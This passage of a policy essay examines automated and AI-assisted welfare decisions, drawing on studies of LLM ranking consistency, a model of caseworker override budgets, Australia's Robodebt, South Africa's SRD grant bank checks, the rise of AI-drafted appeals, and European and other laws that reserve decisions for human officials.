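Two small AI models did poorly at ranking hundreds of real households. The researchers used models they could run on their own computers because the records were confidential. The models had seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model ranked the same households twice, and its two rankings agreed at between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The rankings also had almost no relation to the official scores, though caseworkers did not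 follow those scores closely either.

*Can LLMs Rank?*, a sequel by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), shows that a model can be inconsistent in two ways. Its ranking may change from one run to the next, or it may be circular, with household A before B, B before C, and C before A. If the ranking is circular, a family's place in the queue depends on how the software breaks the circle. Of three small models, the one with the least circular rankings was not the most stable between runs, so an agency has to check for both problems.

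These results are weak evidence about the strongest models. They may still matter to an agency that can run only small models on its own computers and whose privacy rules keep its files there. Moon and colleagues also point out that child welfare staff discuss unclear cases with coworkers and supervisors, and that language models on their own do not reproduce this process.

### How caseworkers ration their exceptions

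Human officials cannot make exceptions freely, because an exception may use up a bed, a supervisor's patience or an hour of paperwork. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) describes a caseworker who can override the standing rule only a fixed number of times over a fixed number of cases. The rule gives each place to the neediest household, but sometimes another household would benefit more. In each case, the caseworker sees how much an override would gain and must decide whether to use one or save it.

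She should use an override only if the gain exceeds what the override would be worth later. The total benefit she can expect from *n* remaining cases with *k* overrides left is *V*(*n*, *k*). When *n* cases remain, including the present one, the gain must therefore exceed *V*(*n* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1).

Suppose she has one override left, and the gain from using it in each case is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. On the last case she should use it whatever the gain, which will average 0.5. With two cases left, she should therefore use it on the first only if the gain is above 0.5. Half the time it will be, and the gain will then average 0.75. Otherwise she keeps an override worth 0.5. An override with two cases left is thus worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625, so that is the gain she should require before using it when three cases are left. With ten left, the threshold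 is about 0.85.

A family whose gain would be 0.6 gets the exception if it comes second to last, but not if it comes third to last. The caseworker has acted sensibly both times, and the family cannot know that its place in the queue decided the outcome. The thresholds are lower if many cases offer no gain. If only half the cases offer any gain, she should use the override for a gain above 0.25 when two cases are left and above about 0.39 when three are left.

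Pokharel and his co-authors prove that doubling the gain from every exception would not change how often a caseworker should use her overrides. That depends on how the gains are distributed. If a rare exception might save a life, she should hold overrides back for it. If most exceptions do a similar amount of good, she has little reason to wait.

The researchers compared this model with records of placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers used their own judgement to assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. A simple program learned the usual pattern of placements, and the researchers counted each departure from it as an override. Caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter when the usual pattern pointed to transitional housing if places there had recently become free. This fits the idea that scarcity limits discretion.

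Overrides were most common on Mondays, and more common in October, when the American federal fiscal year starts, than in most later months. The odds of an override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. If overrides made up 20 percent of placements from Tuesday to Friday, they would make up almost 24 percent on Mondays. Caseworkers may have been spending a limited budget early, as the model predicts when gains are similar. But Pokharel and his co-authors caution that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern. Households that had waited all weekend, for example, may have been in worse trouble by Monday.

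Impatience does not affect a model that decides benefit claims, so it could apply the same threshold for exceptions throughout the week. This is an advantage over officials when paperwork or nervous managers limit exceptions. When a shortage of beds limits them, software has to ration the beds too. The agency could at least publish how the software does this, something caseworkers can seldom do for their own decisions.

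### Who would decide how lenient a model is

If training made models as good as a sensible caseworker at making exceptions, people would no longer be the only ones able to identify cases where a rule gives the wrong result. Defenders of exceptions could accept such a model, since they mainly want somebody or something to be able to depart from the rule. The case that machines decide more fairly than people would also be stronger, because the model would apply the same degree of leniency to everyone.

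Tasioulas's argument about answerability would still hold, because it does not depend on machines deciding badly. Eisikovits and Feldman's concern about lost practice would become more serious, because agencies would have less reason to let staff decide. People would still need strong rights to contest decisions. After training, the models in the flour experiment gave explanations that closely resembled people's, but this does not show that the reasons they gave produced their decisions.

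Walzer's claim that the public should make its own laws would become more important, because a model's leniency is a policy. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a hardship waiver, with hardship scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model that grants waivers above 0.5 will help 5,000 of them, and one with a threshold of 0.6 will help 4,000. Someone could take the waiver away from 1,000 people by changing one setting or buying a new version of the model, and no caseworker would have to turn anyone away.

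The companies that build the models currently decide much of this. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 came from their developers. Companies can also limit how customers train a model. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues wanted to train GPT-4o on explanations from all ten scenarios, but OpenAI's platform rejected five of the sets, including the one for the food stamp scenario, under its usage policies and did not identify the offending examples. A supplier could likewise stop a welfare agency from training a model to be kinder to families.

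An agency that can train its own model must decide whose decisions about exceptions the model should learn from. The 303 Americans were generous, but they did not have to pay for the food stamps. A model trained on Dutch recovery decisions from before 2019 would learn to demand full repayment. Experienced caseworkers may provide the best examples if they record their real reasons, but they were not elected to set the limits of a benefit.

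A legislature could keep control without reading any code. It could approve a few hundred invented cases, each with the answer it wants, including the family on $151 and the father in hospital, and require the agency to rerun them whenever the model changes. The agency would publish the results and keep other cases secret so that a supplier could not train the model to pass. Voters influence courts through appointments, and Posner and Saran doubt that they would accept judgement by a machine they cannot influence in a similar way. Public test cases would give voters that influence, and parties would probably fight over the answers as they now fight over judges.

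## Whether appeals reach the people who were wronged

Even a model that passes every public test case will sometimes refuse someone who qualifies, and governments mostly rely on appeals to correct these mistakes. The case for strong rights to contest decisions depends on wronged people using them. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually good test of whether they do, because a class action later established how many of its debts were false.

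### How averaging produced debts

Robodebt spread a claimant's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as real earnings. Suppose a man earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then has no income and claims benefits for the other 13. Averaging assigns A$500 to every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts his benefit by 50 cents for each dollar of income, he appears to owe A$250 for each of the 13 fortnights he was on benefits, or A$3,250 in total, although he owes nothing.

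Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose income never changes. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), the Australian legal scholar Terry Carney points out that the departments concerned already had data showing that many claimants' incomes did change.

A government that claims a debt normally has to prove it, but Robodebt required the man to disprove it, at first through an online service. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. If his employer had closed or he had thrown his payslips away, the average still applied. Carney gives this reversal of the burden of proof as one reason the scheme was unlawful.

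Because no official investigated each case, the department could raise 20,000 debts a week, as many as its staff had calculated by hand in a year. By Carney's account, it raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, more than the 470,000 debts the government promised in 2020 to repay. Repayments, cancelled debts and compensation now total about A$2.4 billion, and the Federal Court approved the latest settlement in June 2026. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

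### Rulings that cancelled one debt at a time

A claimant could ask the department to review a debt and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which charged no fee and decided the case afresh. On 8 March 2017 Carney, as a tribunal member, gave detailed reasons why the scheme was unlawful, in the first of five such decisions. His article therefore assesses events in which he took part.

His rulings helped the people who had appealed and almost nobody else. The tribunal did not normally publish decisions at this first level. If the department had appealed to the second level, the cases and any findings about Robodebt would have become public, but it did not appeal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the finding of the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The Commission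 also found that the department's silence spared the government bad publicity.

Carney's decisions were not isolated. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister cited 424 tribunal cases about averaging and accused earlier governments of the rival party of pretending the decisions "weren't happening". Some officials may not have read the decisions. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Commission that she had not read a key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, or about 33 per person. She had also not read legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful.

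Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court. The Royal Commission's July 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). In its formal response, the Australian Government acknowledged the Commission's finding that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the court did.

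The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them about appeals. It recommended that the benefits agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a statute expressly allows collection. It also recommended that significant tribunal rulings reach department heads, and that the tribunal publish first-level rulings that raise important legal points.

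Parliament has since replaced the tribunal. The new tribunal's leaders can refer a recurring problem to ministers and department heads, who must report within three months on what they have done. Nothing forces them to fix the problem. The first referral, in December 2024, concerned how the department had assigned people's earnings to particular fortnights. By then the department had already paused the recovery of affected debts, a much faster response than under Robodebt.

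Carney thinks the reforms protect individuals fairly well but remain weak against errors that affect thousands of people, because a tribunal learns only of decisions that someone appeals. For instance, the new tribunal did not detect that automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments had not followed the law since April 2022.

### How few people appeal

About one in every 2,000 false Robodebt debts reached the tribunal. Carney believes no one anywhere had been able to calculate such a rate before, because an agency seldom finds out how many of its decisions were wrong. At that rate, an error affecting 10,000 people would produce about five tribunal cases a year or two later, scattered among thousands of others.

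The figure leaves out people whose debts the department itself cancelled, and nobody knows how many there were. The department had not labelled Robodebt cases, so the Commission's researchers had to search tribunal files by hand for suspiciously steady earnings, and they could not do the same for internal reviews.

Elsewhere more people appeal, but still a minority. In the early years of Personal Independence Payment, Britain's main disability benefit, claimants appealed against roughly 10 percent of initial decisions, and tribunals overturned about 5 percent of all initial decisions. Many initial decisions had been correct or generous, so the share of wronged people who appealed was probably higher than 10 percent. In the United States, the health research organisation KFF found that patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older people, appealed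 11.7 percent of refusals to approve treatment in 2023. Insurers reversed 81.7 percent of those appealed refusals at least in part, which is about 10 percent of all refusals.

An agency can present a high success rate as proof that its appeals work. Suppose it makes 100,000 wrong decisions. If people appeal 5 percent of them and 60 percent of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects 3,000 decisions, or 3 percent of its errors. The table varies these invented figures. Its last row uses the Robodebt appeal rate, on the generous assumption that every appeal succeeds.

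| Wrong decisions appealed | Appeals that succeed | Corrected, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 3,000 |
| 5% | 90% | 4,500 |
| 20% | 60% | 12,000 |
| 0.05% | 100% | 50 |

Better tribunals could raise the number corrected from 3,000 to 5,000 at most if people still appealed only 5 percent of the wrong decisions.

There is surprisingly little evidence about which wronged people don't appeal. Carney cites a review of research which concludes that the work of dealing with the state falls hardest on people with few skills, little knowledge of bureaucracy and little confidence in handling it. Studies have found this among Australians who claim benefits, but not yet among those who might appeal. The same is probably true of appeals, since they usually require more reading, documents and patience than the original claim.

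Before they can appeal, claimants must also realise that something is wrong. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter on Australian social services, describes debt calculations that arrived as printouts full of acronyms, laid out for the staff who entered the data. Internal reviewers had little time and tended to check basic matters, such as whether the claimant had a partner, so they could miss less obvious errors. The chapter contrasts this with student support in Sweden, where case officers explained discrepancies and let people correct wrong information immediately.

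### A million appeals a month in South Africa

South Africa has a very different problem. Huge numbers of people appeal, and almost all of them lose. In May 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults with little or no income. Roughly 8 million people now receive it, at R370 (about US$23) a month. Since April 2022, people have had to apply online. When the new rules took effect, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, partly because the government had also lowered the income limit, which it later raised.

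An applicant may not have more than R624 a month. In *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*, an investigation for the campaign group Open Secrets, May (2026) explains how the social security agency checks this. Each month it sends the banks a list of people, and each bank's program adds up the money that entered their accounts and reports whether the total exceeds R624. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother, lost her grant in January 2023 after she received R1,000 towards her own mother's burial.

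An agency manager told Open Secrets that errors were unlikely because the program only adds up deposits. The sum in Sibya's case was presumably correct. The mistake was counting burial money as income, which rechecking the arithmetic could not have revealed. Under the regulations, people who appealed could not submit evidence they had left out of their application, and the online form did not let them add an explanation or a document, so an appeal largely repeated the check that had gone wrong.

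Two civil society organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged these rules. Their evidence included a 2021 estimate by university researchers that outdated employment records led the agency to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria largely agreed with them. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala held that the state could not lawfully require people to apply online, and that the database checks and the bank check were unreasonable. He thought it "absurd" to expect poor applicants to keep the government's databases up to date, and concluded that the state was using the checks to save money by excluding people who qualified.

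During the case the government conceded that its appeal process was too narrow. *Breaking barriers* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fasken, notes that the court required the government to let people bring new evidence when they appeal. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court also ordered the government to accept applications in person, increase the grant over time and raise the income limit in line with living costs.

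The government appealed, which suspended these orders. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that Jason Brickhill, who represented the two organisations, told the hearing on 25 August 2026 that people lodge a million appeals a month and that the tribunal refuses 99 percent of them. He said this should be "a massive red flag". Some people probably appeal repeatedly, since the agency rechecks incomes every month.

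A refusal rate of 99 percent could be correct if nearly everyone who appeals has too much money to qualify for the grant. But if one appellant in ten did qualify, 100,000 appeals a month should succeed, and on Brickhill's figures only 10,000 do. Opposing lawyers told the court that about 15 million people go through the system each month and about 8.5 million are approved. Roughly one refusal in six or seven therefore leads to an appeal, a far higher rate than under Robodebt.

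The state's lawyers answered that rejected applicants learn the reason and can have the database corrected, after which the appeal tribunal checks the new information. They also argued that officials could never deal with 15 million people in person, and that payments would stop if the court ordered a new system of checks. The treasury said that it could not afford a wider grant. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the treasury put the cost at up to R139 billion a year, and that the judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The country may be unable to pay everyone who qualifies, which is a serious point, but it supports a lower income limit or a smaller grant, which parliament and voters could see, rather than refusing people because of a burial contribution.

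The court had not ruled by 25 November 2026. The government has extended the grant until March 2028, and its contracts with the banks run until July 2027. The contracts also cover child support, disability and old-age grants, and the banks check the recipients of these grants every six months.

Legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. The case offers little evidence about advanced AI, because adding up deposits doesn't require it. A language model could use Sibya's explanation to distinguish burial money from income, but only if the rules allowed her to submit an explanation.

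### Appeals against a formula

Australia came close to a similar restriction in its support for disabled people. In 2021 the agency that runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme proposed to replace caseworkers' evaluations with scores from standard tests. Software would have used the scores to match each person to one of 400 template budgets. According to *The Automated Welfare State*, the agency wanted to treat people more equally, including those who could not supply a good set of recent medical reports. Critics called this "robo-planning" and expected smaller, less suitable packages. The government shelved the plan that July.

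In the home-care programme for older people that began in November 2025, an assessor fills in a standard questionnaire and an algorithm sets the funding level from the answers. Assessors can no longer override the result. Under similar plans the disability agency had in late 2025, software would calculate a budget from a standard assessment, and the tribunal could order a new assessment but not set a different budget.

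Suppose an older woman tells the assessor that she cooks for herself, but her daughter knows that she often leaves the gas on. If a reviewer corrects that answer, the formula may give her more help. But if every answer is accurate and the formula gives too little weight to her living alone, a new assessment will produce the same funding level. She then needs someone who is allowed to depart from the formula. Under the design described in 2025, the assessor could not do so, and neither could the tribunal in the disability scheme.

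The restriction exists because free overrides could give people with the same needs different budgets. But staff who cannot change a result openly may find other ways to change it. Caseworkers in Ontario developed complicated workarounds when welfare software took away their discretion, and an Australian assessor could adjust the answers until the score seemed right. An override with written reasons would at least leave a record that managers could check for favouritism.

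### When a complaint costs almost nothing to write

Claimants can now use a chatbot to write a well-organised appeal in minutes, and several British institutions suspect that many are doing so. In England and Wales, people can ask the Administrative Court to review whether a public body acted lawfully. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, count 2,630 such applications in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in all of 2025 and 2,953 in 2024. Most of the rise came from a category that includes social security, housing and planning, which had 1,670 applications in those six months, compared with 2,204 in all of 2025.

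Mr Justice Chamberlain, the judge in charge of the court, told a meeting in June that he suspected people without lawyers were using AI to file claims. Guy and Tomlinson treat this as an interesting theory. They would expect AI to affect cheap complaint procedures more than judicial review, which costs money, and they note that such caseloads rose and fell long before chatbots. They suggest checking whether judges now reject more applications at the first stage, which might indicate that chatbots are producing weak claims.

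Employment tribunals hear disputes between workers and employers, not benefit appeals, but they face the same pressure. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the backlog of individual claims grew by 55 percent to 64,000 in the year to March, and that judges warned AI was making submissions longer and more complicated. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) puts the backlog at about 70,000 by the end of June and notes that the judges' evidence about AI is anecdotal. In Australia, language models have drastically increased the work of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies, according to Boughey's *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

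The caseloads have grown, but these counts do not show how much of the growth AI caused. They also do not show whether the new appellants would otherwise have stayed silent, or would have complained anyway and now complain more often and at greater length. A tribunal could find out by asking appellants whether they had help from a chatbot and whether they had appealed before, and by comparing their incomes and education with those of earlier appellants.

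Chatbots should help most when writing is the main obstacle. A Robodebt claimant could have photographed the letter and asked what it meant, and a good model might have detected that the department had recorded identical income every fortnight, the clue the Commission's researchers later used. The claimant would still have needed payslips or bank statements to prove her real income. In South Africa, a chatbot could not help someone without a phone, and until the rules change, even a well-written appeal there cannot include new evidence.

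### The pressure to automate appeals

More appeals can mean longer waits for everyone. Suppose a benefits tribunal receives 14,000 appeals a year and can just keep up. If chatbots triple that number and the tribunal hires nobody, it will have a backlog of 28,000 cases after a year, which is two years' work. Some people who would once have won within months will wait years. Guy and Tomlinson observe that such sustained pressure often leads governments to restructure appeals, which can affect the quality of justice people receive.

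The British government expects AI to save billions in public services, but citizens' own use of AI may use up some of those savings. Guillaud (2026), in *L’IA pour faire des économies dans le secteur public ?*, cites *The Economist*'s description of an AI arms race between the state and its citizens, which the state may not win. The obvious next step is for public bodies to use AI to answer what citizens write with it.

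Software might be fine for sorting cases, finding missing documents and spotting when hundreds of appeals concern the same mistake. It could also grant an appeal when new evidence plainly meets the rule, with random checks to catch forged documents. Letting it refuse appeals is riskier, because a program that uses the same data and the same definition of income as the one that made the decision will confirm the error and make the original decision look sound, as has happened in South Africa.

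Having people decide every refusal would be expensive but conceivable. If an official spent 15 minutes on each of South Africa's million monthly appeals, the work would take 250,000 hours a month, or about 1,700 full-time staff working 150 hours each. The government could probably reduce that number by no longer counting gifts for a funeral as income, which would remove the reason for many of the appeals.

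## Laws and procedures that reserve decisions for people

Whether an official ever looks at a refusal depends on the laws that bind the agency. Legislatures have tried to keep people involved in four ways: forbidding full automation where the law leaves the agency a choice, giving individuals the right to have a person step in, imposing duties on agencies that use AI, and building exceptions and personal contact into ordinary procedure.

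One case can show how differently these laws work. Suppose a benefits agency's program sends a mother a demand for €1,800 and gives her six weeks to object. She goes into hospital after a week and comes home at the end of the eighth week. A week later she sends her objection with a letter from the hospital. A program compares the date with the deadline and rejects the objection because it is three weeks late.

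### Barring full automation where the law leaves a choice

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority fully automate a decision only if another legal provision allows that kind of automation and the law leaves the authority no discretion. Officials must also make any decision that involves a "margin of assessment", meaning a judgment that courts will not fully review, such as the assessment of a candidate's performance in an exam.

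Verboeket and van den Brink explain in *Netherlands* (2026) that no general statute authorises automated decisions by Dutch public authorities, but that authorities are presumed free to use an algorithm unless a law forbids it. The tax service and the student finance agency issue large numbers of decisions under fixed rules with no official involved.

The German bar does not extend to tax and social security, which have their own procedural codes. These codes do not mention discretion, and they let an agency automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. For example, the tax code requires an official to look at a return if the taxpayer has used a special free-text field to explain something unusual. Other agencies could add such a field cheaply, though it only helps people who know what it does.

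Finland's rules on automated decisions, in force since May 2023, apply across public administration. An authority may automate a matter only if it has determined in advance that such matters need no individual consideration, or if an official has already dealt with any part that needs it. The program must follow rules that people wrote beforehand. This excludes systems that learn their own rules, and presumably also a large language model that decides what counts as hardship. The authority must tell people when a decision was automated, and they normally have the right to a free review by an official. The authority must also record who is responsible for the system, because Parliament's constitutional committee had objected that earlier plans left it unclear who was responsible for automated decisions.

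A legislature can avoid either country's bar by replacing standards with rules. Suppose a statute lets an agency accept a late objection if refusing it would be unreasonable. The agency has discretion, so an official must decide. Parliament then amends the statute to require the agency to reject any objection more than 14 days late. The agency then has no discretion, so a program can lawfully reject these objections. Australia's home-care programme for older people removed discretion in a similar way when it stopped assessors from overriding the funding formula.

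A bar on automating discretionary decisions may encourage a government that wants to automate a benefit to leave out a hardship clause, because the clause creates discretion. It would be better to let a program handle ordinary claims and have an official decide any request for an exception. Finland's rules allow this because the test is whether a particular matter needs individual consideration.

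The German ban covers only fully automated decisions. Agencies can therefore avoid it without a change in the law by having an official click "approve", even though such officials often correct very little.

The mother would do fairly well in Germany, where authorities must reopen a deadline for anyone who missed it through no fault of their own and asks within two weeks after the obstacle has gone. She asked after one week. Because this rule leaves the authority no discretion, section 35a alone would not guarantee that an official handles her request. Under the social security code, her hospital letter would be a reason for an official to take the case, but only if a person or a program passes the letter on. In Finland, an official would have to decide her request for review. But if the statute set a strict 14-day limit, an official in either country would have to reject her objection, as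 the program did.

### A right to bring in a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly serious way. The Court of Justice of the EU reads this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person does not invoke it.

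The prohibition does not apply if a contract makes the automated decision necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can always demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Public authorities mostly rely on the third, which leaves the choice of safeguards to the legislature.

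The Dutch legislature used this freedom broadly. It allowed automated decisions that are necessary for a legal duty or a public task, as long as they do not involve profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. For public authorities, the ordinary objection procedure is supposed to provide the human check. If a program rejects late objections, the mother never reaches the check that the exception relies on.

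Two rulings have made Article 22 harder to evade. In the *SCHUFA* case, decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a German woman a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Two organisations therefore cannot avoid the prohibition by dividing the work between them. The reasoning could also cover a risk score that one public body calculates and another nearly always follows, but the Court did not say how often someone must follow a score before the prohibition applies.

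In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that such a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The company may be able to comply by showing how different data would have changed the result. If it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

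The word "actually" rules out a respectable justification that had no effect on the result. Enforcing this will be difficult if the company chooses which alternative data to present, a problem Huang and Grote call explanation hacking.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its reach depends on what counts as human involvement. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, and that a token gesture is not enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had removed several drivers from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part in the decisions little more than symbolic.

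An agency that claims meaningful human involvement should be able to show what the reviewer saw, how much time she had, and that she could have decided differently without asking the people who run the program.

Britain has moved away from a general prohibition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, allows most automated decisions if the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them respond to it and contest it, and provides human intervention if they ask. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, but ministers can specify by regulation, with parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful. A government under pressure to save money could set that standard very low.

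The European Commission proposed its own change to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Among other things, the change would have made clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states then discussed the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise draft from these talks appeared to drop the change to Article 22, though the draft was only a negotiating position. The outcome matters less for benefit claimants than it may seem, because national laws can already authorise automated decisions about them.

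The mother's hospital letter is health data, so both EU and British law restrict a program that bases its decision on it. A program that ignores the letter and compares two dates treats her worse but faces fewer restrictions. In Britain she could demand that a person review the rejection, but this would help her only if the reviewer is allowed to accept a late objection. Otherwise the reviewer will compare the same two dates and reach the same result.

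### Duties on agencies that use AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties that apply before anyone complains, unlike rights that protect only the people who invoke them. It classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits.

Under Article 14, the developer must design such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The agency must appoint overseers with the necessary training and authority. Article 27 requires a public body to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, how they might be harmed, who will oversee the system and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. Article 86 gives a person harmed by a decision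 the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles requires a person to decide the case. One overseer may be responsible for thousands of decisions, and the agency doesn't have to show by experiment that its overseers catch errors, which Green would require.

The Act's definition of AI leaves a larger gap. It covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and the preamble excludes those that only carry out rules people wrote. The program that calculated Dutch childcare allowances, the averaging in Robodebt and the South African bank check would probably fall outside it. An agency could therefore avoid the Act's duties by using a crude program instead of a sophisticated one. The Act also exempts systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. A developer might claim this exemption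 for a tool that summarises case files.

National courts have filled part of this gap. In 2017 the Dutch Council of State required the authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind AERIUS, a program that calculates nitrogen pollution for permits, so that people could challenge decisions based on it. In 2019 Italy's Council of State ruled on a program that had assigned teachers to schools, some far from their homes. The court held that people must be able to learn how such a program works, and that a person must be able to check, confirm or reject its result. Neither ruling depends on whether the program counts as AI.

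Challenging a program can still be complicated. Verboeket and van den Brink point out that a Dutch citizen must go to an administrative court to challenge a decision in her own case, but to a civil court to challenge an agency's general use of the program.

The AI Act's duties for benefits systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In March, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that the member states and the European Parliament had both adopted positions in favour of postponing them to 2 December 2027. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the member states confirmed a compromise with Parliament on 13 May. Under a timetable in IAPP's *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, Parliament would vote in June and the changes would take effect on 1 August, one day before the old deadline.

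On that timetable, Articles 14 and 27 would not bind benefits agencies in December 2026. The Commission had not proposed to postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86. But that article covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission had proposed to postpone the rules that define them, so it would be unclear whether a claimant was entitled to an explanation under it. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply.

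Italy went further in Law 132, in force since October 2025. Its article on public administration allows AI only to support officials' decisions. The person who decides keeps full power over the decision and is solely responsible for it. A claimant therefore has someone to hold to account, as Tasioulas wants. But the law provides no extra money for the work and sets no minimum time for it. An official with two minutes for each file would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, solely responsible for decisions she could not check.

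Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers systems that follow fixed rules and systems that learn from data, including those that only assist an official. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that assesses its impact on a scale from I to IV. At levels I and II, the system may make the decision without human involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also publish the assessment, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

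This graduated approach makes more sense than one rule for every decision, but each department scores its own system and has an incentive to score it low. The directive is government policy, not a statute, so a breach does not by itself give a claimant a right to sue. It does not bind the provinces, which run most welfare programmes.

If the mother's agency were in Canada, the level assigned to rejecting her late objection would depend on whether the person filling in the questionnaire considered what happens to her afterwards. The rejection might look like a level I decision because it is a small administrative step, but if it ends her only chance to contest a debt of €1,800, its effect is hard to reverse.

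The AI Act would not cover a program that compares two dates. If the agency used a language model to read late objections and recommend which to accept, the Act probably would apply once its duties took effect. The impact assessment might then help people like her before any letter went out, because the agency would have to consider who is likely to be harmed, and seriously ill people are an obvious group. The right to an explanation would help her less, because she would learn that her objection was three weeks late, which she already knows.

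### Hardship clauses, proportionality and ways to reach a person

The remaining laws change what an agency may or must do for an unusual case, whatever technology it uses. A hardship clause is usually part of a particular statute. German tax offices, for example, can waive a tax if collecting it would be unfair in the individual case. A general proportionality test serves a similar purpose across many statutes, including those that lack a hardship clause, whether by oversight or by choice.

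These powers protect people when a harsh rule is applied correctly, which a right to an explanation cannot do. An agency can legally undermine these powers by interpreting them strictly or by not telling people about them. A legislature can also draft them too narrowly, as the Dutch parliament did for childcare benefits.

People who cannot use a government website also need another way to make requests. In June 2022 France's highest administrative court ruled that the government could keep requiring foreigners to apply online for residence permits only if it helped people who had difficulty with the website and offered an alternative to those who still could not use it. A Dutch law in force since January 2026 gives people a right to deal with authorities electronically but leaves them free to use paper, and it requires authorities to provide suitable support. The option to use paper protects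 people only if the agency processes letters as promptly as online forms.

The most ambitious attempt to combine such measures is a Dutch bill, the *Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb*, which would strengthen the safeguards in the General Administrative Law Act (Awb). The Awb governs nearly all dealings between Dutch citizens and public authorities.

### What the Dutch bill would change

The government announced the bill in its response to the first parliamentary report on the childcare affair and published a draft for consultation in 2024. The explanatory memorandum, internetconsultatie.nl's *Consultatieversie Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb*, adopts a parliamentary committee's definition of the *menselijke maat* as doing justice to citizens' interests when making and carrying out policy and law. It also relies on a 2017 report by the government's scientific council about *doenvermogen*,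 the capacity to make a plan, act on it and keep going. Many people have less of this capacity than the state assumes, and illness, divorce or dismissal can temporarily reduce it in anyone, including people with university degrees.

The central change concerns proportionality. The Awb already contains a proportionality test, but in March 2023 a special chamber of the Council of State, which included judges from the other highest courts, held that the test does not apply when an Act of Parliament dictates the outcome. Courts can depart from such an Act only because of circumstances the legislature did not take into account. The Council said in its press release that it had run up against the harshness of the law.

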